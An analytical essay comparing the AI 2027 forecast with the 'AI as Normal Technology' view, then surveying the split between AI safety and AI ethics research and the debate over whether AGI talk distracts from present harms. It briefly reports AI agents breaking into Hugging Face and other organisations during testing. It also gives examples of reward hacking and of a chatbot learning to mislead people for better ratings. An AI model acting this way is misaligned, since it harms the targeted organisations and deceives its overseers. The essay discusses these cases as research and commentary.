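The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next. To describe how much this helps, *AI 2027* uses a "progress multiplier". If OpenBrain's researchers, with AI, improve their training methods as much in one week as they would have in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The scenario reaches that level in early 2026, and then these milestones follow in 2027:

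| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, better, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder | March |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December |

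OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still take time and computing power, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running. The scenario calls this judgement "research taste" and describes it as hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. Once AI has better research taste than people, the multiplier reaches about 50.

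The argument depends most on the link between automated coding and automated research. OpenBrain needs a year to make four years of progress in its methods with a multiplier of 4, and about a month with a multiplier of 50. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year, with wide error margins. They estimated how long each step would take human researchers, then shortened it according to how much AI would help. If AI is slow to acquire research taste, most of that time saving disappears.

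Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence even if it happened. A system that improved itself would still have to test drugs on patients and learn how a particular company works. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, where many experiments run on an AI company's own computers and don't involve patients or regulators. AI research may be one of the fields where outside limits matter least, and *AI 2027* depends on AI automating it first.

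### What each view asks governments to do

The AI Futures Project answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of its claims. Most of the disagreement comes down to these questions:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly limits AI's effects? | Making it dependable and changing how people work | Its abilities, which will grow rapidly once AI automates AI research |
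| Does "superintelligence" make sense? | Not as people usually describe it | Yes |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes, and it may not be especially hard | Only while AI is fairly weak |
| How should we treat risks that may turn out to be zero? | Study them, but don't base drastic measures on them | Prepare for them now |

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and explain the term using the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements could show which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research can similarly show whether the risk from misaligned AI is real. But a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is worth preparing for while astronomers gather more measurements, especially if the preparations take years. Uncertainty about misalignment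 is likewise a poor reason to delay preparing for it while researchers study the risk.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. This includes improving cybersecurity, screening orders for materials that could be used to make biological weapons, and protecting whistleblowers. The paper opposes nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing its developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that such rules are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies, and that a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depended on it.

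*AI 2027* describes a possible future and says it isn't a recommendation. Its authors have since published a policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A mid-2026 update from their AI Futures Project says their model can now estimate the effects of slowing the leading developers by reducing their computing power. Such a slowdown would be close to the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

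Some policies suit both views, but the views conflict on openness. Open-weight models spread power among many users and defenders, which is good if the main danger is people misusing AI or dominating others with it, but bad if the main danger is an uncontrollable system, because open weights make such a system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting openness while staying ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

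The essay's economic argument doesn't depend on its safety argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that many readers, including the journalist Derek Thompson, find the essay useful on economics but unconvincing on safety. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

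### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, a third author of *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together. Participants in a July workshop had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists eleven points of agreement. The most important ones are about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

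The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. *AI 2027* argues that current progress leads to strong AGI and will accelerate once AI automates research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. They accept that if strong AGI arrives within ten years, their view has failed or is no longer useful.

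Their shared expectations were more specific:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests.
- In early 2029, the world would still look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.
- Even at the end of 2029, it wouldn't be very surprising if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

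AI is improving on tests at least as fast as the statement forecast. The statement named even ARC-AGI-3 as a test that AI might master, and a year later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, though only with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

The forecast about science already looks too cautious. Within ten months, an OpenAI model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Few people who read the forecast in 2025 would have expected that result in 2026, although it is debatable whether the model worked "independently", since a person may have chosen the problem. Both sides made this mistake, so it doesn't favour either.

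They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for rapid self-improvement in secret. They supported independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

### Libraries, bureaucracies and the word "normal"

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and not primarily intelligent agents. The article belongs to a line of work that compares models with writing, print and markets. Co-author Cosma Shalizi explains on his website that ideas always pass from one mind to another in some external form, such as speech or a diagram, and that a cultural technology changes how that happens, as printing did. He writes that LLMs "are not so much minds as a new form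 of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

The comparison with a library fits a chatbot that explains a tax form using what thousands of people have written about tax. It fits less well with the OpenAI agents that spent days breaking into Hugging Face. But Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) also compares models with bureaucracies, which can pursue an aim for years without having minds of their own. That comparison fits agents better, though it is less reassuring, because people sometimes lose control of bureaucracies.

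Farrell and colleagues discuss what large models are, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss how technologies spread. Someone could think of a model as a mind and still expect hospitals to take twenty years to adopt it.

Other critics think "normal" is the wrong word. A contributor to the forum thread *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* says the word brings to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar praises the label as a catchphrase but expects people to misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to make clear that they opposed the view that AI is an exception to history.

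Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to similar complaints that powerful technologies usually have unpredictable effects on society, as cars and social media did. That is true, but with AI the machine itself is also unpredictable. An engineer can predict what an electric motor will do, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were surprised by what their own agents did in tests.

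Those incidents also challenge the guide's central claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. The agents broke into real organisations while their developers were still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that better isolation is the kind of defence they recommend. This is a fair answer, but it means that some of the risk arises before any customer has had time to adapt.

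### Checking both against 2026

METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

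*AI 2027* started from METR's earlier finding that AI's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete, was doubling every four months. It said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be only about 58 hours by then and would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. Progress has therefore been about as fast as the recent trend suggested, but it hasn't accelerated nearly enough to match the scenario's dates.

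This does little to help us decide between the two views, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. It is more useful to look at evidence about what happens after AI helps write code.

In a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise if, for example, coding were 36% of the work of releasing a program and the rest were planning, testing and getting approval. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30% if nothing else changed, and even cutting coding time to zero would raise them by only 56%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, although *AI 2027* also allows for such bottlenecks when it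 gives its superhuman coders a multiplier of only 4.

Evidence from inside the AI companies bears more directly on the link that *AI 2027* depends on. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Doubling in seven months is fast, but staff presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can do, and the figure doesn't show how much faster the research as a whole is going.

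Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help only kept progress on trend while research became harder. But the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on progress rising well above the trend, and DeepMind's October figures show no sign of such a rise.

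### How the authors have changed their forecasts

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. It had correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about coding automation. But AI's contribution to the speed of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends most, had fallen further behind than the other measures. The project now thinks this is partly because that contribution was smaller to begin with than it had assumed.

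Other misses concerned society. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey the authors used to track public attention to AI showed no rise. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he conceded that those about its social effects were mostly wrong. This record supports their claim that knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict its effects on society.

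The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. In April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time of the joint statement, the medians for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

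The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The mid-2026 update made the forecasts slightly earlier again.

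One method behind these forecasts extrapolates from coding speed. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding at the leading companies 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, a gain of 1. He expects this gain to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when coding is 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

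The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 times, which may well be an overestimate. The same calculation gives 44 months if it starts from 1.04 and 13 months if it starts from 4. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured because two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

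Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework and worked on measuring the gap it describes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) presents a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he wasn't losing sleep over self-improving AI.

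That condition would make the view very hard to refute if any discontinuity could be declared an exception. But Narayanan and Kapoor have said that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it builds one and its models then improve no faster than before, the most important step in the *AI 2027* forecast will have proved wrong.

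## Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics

Two students who decide to spend their careers making AI less harmful may have hardly any colleagues in common ten years later. A student who expects superintelligence within a decade will probably get advice from a web forum, learn to study the inner workings of language models, and apply to an AI company or a safety nonprofit. A student who has just read about a hospital program that referred too few Black patients for extra care will probably learn to audit systems already in use, interview people whom a bank's software has turned down, and work with lawyers and sociologists.

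### Where the two communities came from

The first student has joined AI safety. The failure its members most want to prevent is a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. The field grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated AGI as a threat to humanity's existence. In 2016 a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into five research problems, which it illustrated with a cleaning robot:

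- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every decision about what to throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping, including on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

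*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of the AI safety community formed outside universities, through career advice, web forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community avoided academia's problems this way, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

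Researchers in AI ethics worry most that AI systems will harm people who already have little power and that nobody will be held accountable. They draw on older research into technology and society, but the field grew quickly once researchers began documenting failures in real products. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, started that year.

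Journalists often call the division a schism. Emily Bender objected in a 2023 post, which OODA Loop republished, that this is ahistorical. She has a point, because a schism splits a single group, and these two had separate origins.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Some ethics researchers object to the intellectual origins of AI safety as well as its priorities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

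The first of the paper's two arguments is about testing. Engineers can use standard methods to check a system with a specific job, but "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to the abstract on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society. A tester can compare a credit-scoring program's decisions with past loans, but can't list every situation that a system meant to do any task will face. Testers can still check for particular dangers, such as whether a model can break into a company's network, but only for those somebody has thought of, so much of the argument still stands.

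The second argument is historical. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement through seven overlapping sets of ideas they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to enhanced humans, life in space or superhuman machines. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres say that the eugenics movement's racism and ableism survive in these ideas.

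In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote a reply from the left with "conspiracy theories" in its title. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) lists the reply alongside an interview with them.

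Even if Gebru and Torres are entirely right about the ancestry, it doesn't show that the worry about AI is mistaken. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which auditors now use to detect discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) similarly recommends separating the general idea of AI safety from particular versions that deserve criticism.

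Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether that is true depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths, and only someone who gives enormous weight to people not yet born would reorganise a career around that. Most people who work on AI safety think the chance is much closer to 1%.

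### How often the two sides write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They worked as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
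2. They used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
3. They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 is pure safety and 0 is pure ethics.
4. They scored authors in the same way from all their papers, and linked any two who had written together. They left out people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors.

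They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people on the same side. They say this is well above chance but don't give the chance figure, which can be worked out from their other results. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 469 of every 1,000 links being within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors regardless of side, about 506 links would have stayed on one side and 494 would have crossed. Researchers therefore worked across the divide about a third as often as they would have by chance.

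The divide is probably less sharp than that. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have a link, because their joint paper would count towards both their scores. Every link between the sides must involve someone with a mixed record. Such people make up 51% of the 4,564 authors, and Roytburg and Miller apparently put them on whichever side they leaned towards. Joint papers also make co-authors' scores more similar. Two people who have only published with each other will always have the same score, so part of the rise from 51% to 83% comes from the method. A fairer test would score each co-author only on papers written without the other.

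Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. This is weak evidence that the connection is fragile, because the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, however the groups are divided. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within one side from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is a better sign that prolific authors help connect the two communities.

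The results for distance are also mixed. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety researchers than from others in their own field.

### What the two literatures share

Researchers who never co-author papers may still work on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of safety laboratories and individual researchers.

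They first looked for words common in one set and rare in the other. Only the ethics papers discussed injustice, facial recognition or the lack of recourse (a way to challenge a decision), while only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks, errors on unfamiliar data or the world after AGI. Some of this contrast comes from comparing ethics conferences with safety laboratories, since a safety researcher who wrote about injustice might well have sent the paper to FAccT.

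To find what the two sets shared, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories from the combined lists. They treated a paper from one field with a category from the other as evidence of overlap. Both fields worked on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, on unreliable tests, on weak governance and on malicious use. The most striking overlap was in methods for learning what people value and getting AI to respect it.

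The two communities often studied the same problems for different purposes. Ethics researchers studied explanations so that people could challenge a decision, while safety researchers studied them to monitor and control a model. When a system's input data starts to differ from its training data, safety researchers asked whether its performance would fall, and ethics researchers asked whether it would become less fair.

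Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own. They classified 95.4% of papers as "disengaged". They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they gave that label to any paper that scored low on both scales. A paper about a more accurate fairness measure has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI, so the figure shows separation rather than hostility. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's whole approach, 26 of them from ethics, and 59 made a serious attempt to join the two. These small counts are approximate, because the researchers' own scores for a sample of papers at first matched the model's only loosely. The match improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

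### One misleading chatbot, two investigations

Suppose a bank's chatbot sometimes tells customers that a loan has no fee for early repayment when it does.

A safety researcher would want to know why the model gives this answer. It may have the fact wrong, or it may have the right information but have learned in training that customers give higher ratings to welcome answers. To tell these apart, the researcher could train a probe, a small program meant to detect from the model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Probes can mislead because they may detect something else, such as whether a sentence contains "not". The researcher might then change the rewards and measure how often the false answer recurs. The larger fear is that a more capable model trained in the same way would learn to mislead the people who supervise it.

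An ethics researcher would want to know who is being misled. Suppose the chatbot gives the false answer in 2% of conversations overall, but the rate is 1% for fluent English speakers and 6% for everyone else, who make up a fifth of its customers. A test that reports only the average would miss this difference. The researcher might interview customers who paid the fee, ask whether they could get their money back, and find out who at the bank had approved the chatbot. The remedies might be a published audit, a complaints process and a rule making the bank liable.

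Either investigation could succeed and leave a serious problem unsolved. People would still be without refunds after the model was retrained, and paying them would not show what the model had learned to do in training. Roytburg and Miller's keywords would probably put the resulting papers in different fields, because "honesty" and "AI deception" count as safety while "misinformation" counts as ethics.

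### Do the two pictures explain the split?

If the split came directly from the two pictures of AI, safety researchers would mostly study future superhuman systems and ethics researchers would mostly study narrow ones. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides a way to check this. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

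Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were about scheming and deception, dangerous abilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy AI. Adding work on supervising very capable systems and on the theory of agents brings the total to 178, or about 8%. Most of the rest examined, attacked or retrained existing models. Ethics researchers have moved well beyond narrow systems. Many now study social bias in language models, so the two communities often work on the same chatbots.

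A researcher's topic is weak evidence of what they fear, though. Someone who expects superintelligence can still experiment only on today's models, and may be studying one to learn how to detect lying in a future system. Safety researchers also publish a lot outside these conferences. The two pictures of AI probably explain why many people entered each field better than they explain the work those people do now.

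The clearest differences in Silva and Oduro's data are in methods and in whose harm the papers mention:

| Share of papers that... | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| examine a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| design attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

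None of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro see this as a sign of whom safety researchers have in mind when they talk about protecting humanity. Some of the gap arises because Silva and Oduro told the language model to count most work on social bias as ethics. But they also found that researchers who showed that toxic-language filters harmed speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, even though a safety measure had caused it.

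### Methods, money, values and grudges

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers rated the severity of four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction, similarly to sociotechnical researchers, who study technology and society together. The two groups disagreed more about how to study these risks, and technical researchers saw less value in research on people. This suggests that researchers are divided more by their training than by their forecasts. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, which the researchers most hostile to the other field probably avoid.

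Research methods also differ widely in cost. One interviewee estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 a paper, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. Researchers who learn the cheaper method will tend to choose questions they can study with it.

Money may also have widened the divide. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, just ahead of ethics at 6.0%. But the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT had given safety researchers a much better system to study, so funding can't explain all of the growth. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also counts money and competition as causes but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

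Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics research as giving priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens. A researcher from each group could agree on every fact and forecast but still choose differently between slightly reducing a danger to everyone and repairing a welfare program that wrongly cuts off 10,000 poor families. Party politics explains less of the disagreement, since people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

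Some of the conflict is personal. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. When *Rolling Stone* later asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks that paper had raised, he called the prospect of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Members of each camp say the other has belittled their work or punished them professionally for it. The open letters of 2023 made the quarrel more public. Bristow and colleagues found the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and thanked their reviewers without naming them.

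### People who fit neither side

Many researchers don't belong clearly to either camp. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 respondents said they worked in more than one research area. Bristow and colleagues also distinguish security specialists, open-source developers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* jokes that ethicists mistake safety people for accelerationists, while accelerationists mistake them for ethicists.

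The names also shift over time. The same researcher describes a colleague who did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff" and who might have said the reverse five years earlier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that if the field's purpose is to reduce harm from AI, its usual emphasis on future catastrophes is too narrow. That definition would also include someone who audits a bank's loan program.

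Institutions can still make people choose between research priorities. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student cared about AI's effects on society and planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

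## Whether talk of AGI distracts from present harms

Researchers in AI ethics often say that talk of AGI, especially of AGI killing everyone, distracts people from the harm AI does now. The argument has three premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, time and money.
2. Talk of AGI takes a share of these.
3. Without that talk, the share would go to present harms.

The first premise is obviously true and the second is partly true, so the argument depends mostly on the third. A newspaper that drops an article about superintelligence may replace it with one about credit scoring or one about football. Talk of AGI could even help by interesting people who had never thought about AI.

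### The letters of 2023

The claim that talk of AGI distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Some of the experts XR Stories interviewed worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention from more pressing issues. But the claim became prominent in 2023, after two public appeals.

The Future of Life Institute's March letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability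 and exploitative labour practices.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the second appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Later that year, Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention.

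*Nature* argued that doomsday talk benefits technology companies because it attracts investment and lets their executives dominate the discussion of regulation. But some executives have also criticized such talk as a distraction. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. Companies that fear strict rules on their largest models have an obvious reason to make this argument.

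People who fear extinction make the reverse complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. This assumes that people who audit credit scores would otherwise be preparing for superintelligence, and most of them plainly wouldn't. The complaint is more plausible for a government office with one budget for everything to do with AI. Some also say that the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated the word with AI ethics, though that would be guilt by association rather than distraction.

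### What five headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of whether the claim holds for individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were Americans in the first and third experiments, and equal numbers of Americans and Britons in the second.

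Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares participants who read the existential headlines with the control group.

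| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would normally look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only three results in the table clearly remained significant: both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm.

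Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it just missed significance after the adjustment. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. "Do not distract" is therefore a little strong as a title, but any distraction of this kind seems to be small. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

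In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Such similar impact ratings are strange if people were picturing the end of humanity.

The experiments have limits that matter for the wider claim. Separate ratings can't show which harm people would put first, because someone can rate both kinds equally high but have time to act on only one. The first two experiments included rankings and a petition, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. The control group had also lived through the letters of 2023, so the comparison measures the effect of five more headlines, not of a year of them.

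A longer message can change beliefs considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% after the Harvard event on AI risk. We don't know whether the audience became less worried about present harms, such as those from credit scoring.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That seems right, because reading five headlines doesn't involve deciding how to spend a research budget.

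### Space in the news

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, says in its introduction that much media attention since ChatGPT has gone to long-term risks and fears of extinction. But existential risk appeared in only 7.24% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues examined.

Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the same articles. If every article on existential risk had discussed discrimination instead, that figure could have risen to at most about 20%. The actual increase would probably have been smaller, because editors would have filled much of the space with other topics.

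The case for neglect is stronger for AI's environmental costs, which Allaham and colleagues found in just 1.86% of articles, about a quarter of the share for existential risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and less about the environment (0.7% versus 2.4%). This pattern is consistent with existential risk displacing coverage of the environment, but right-leaning outlets may simply be less interested in the environment.

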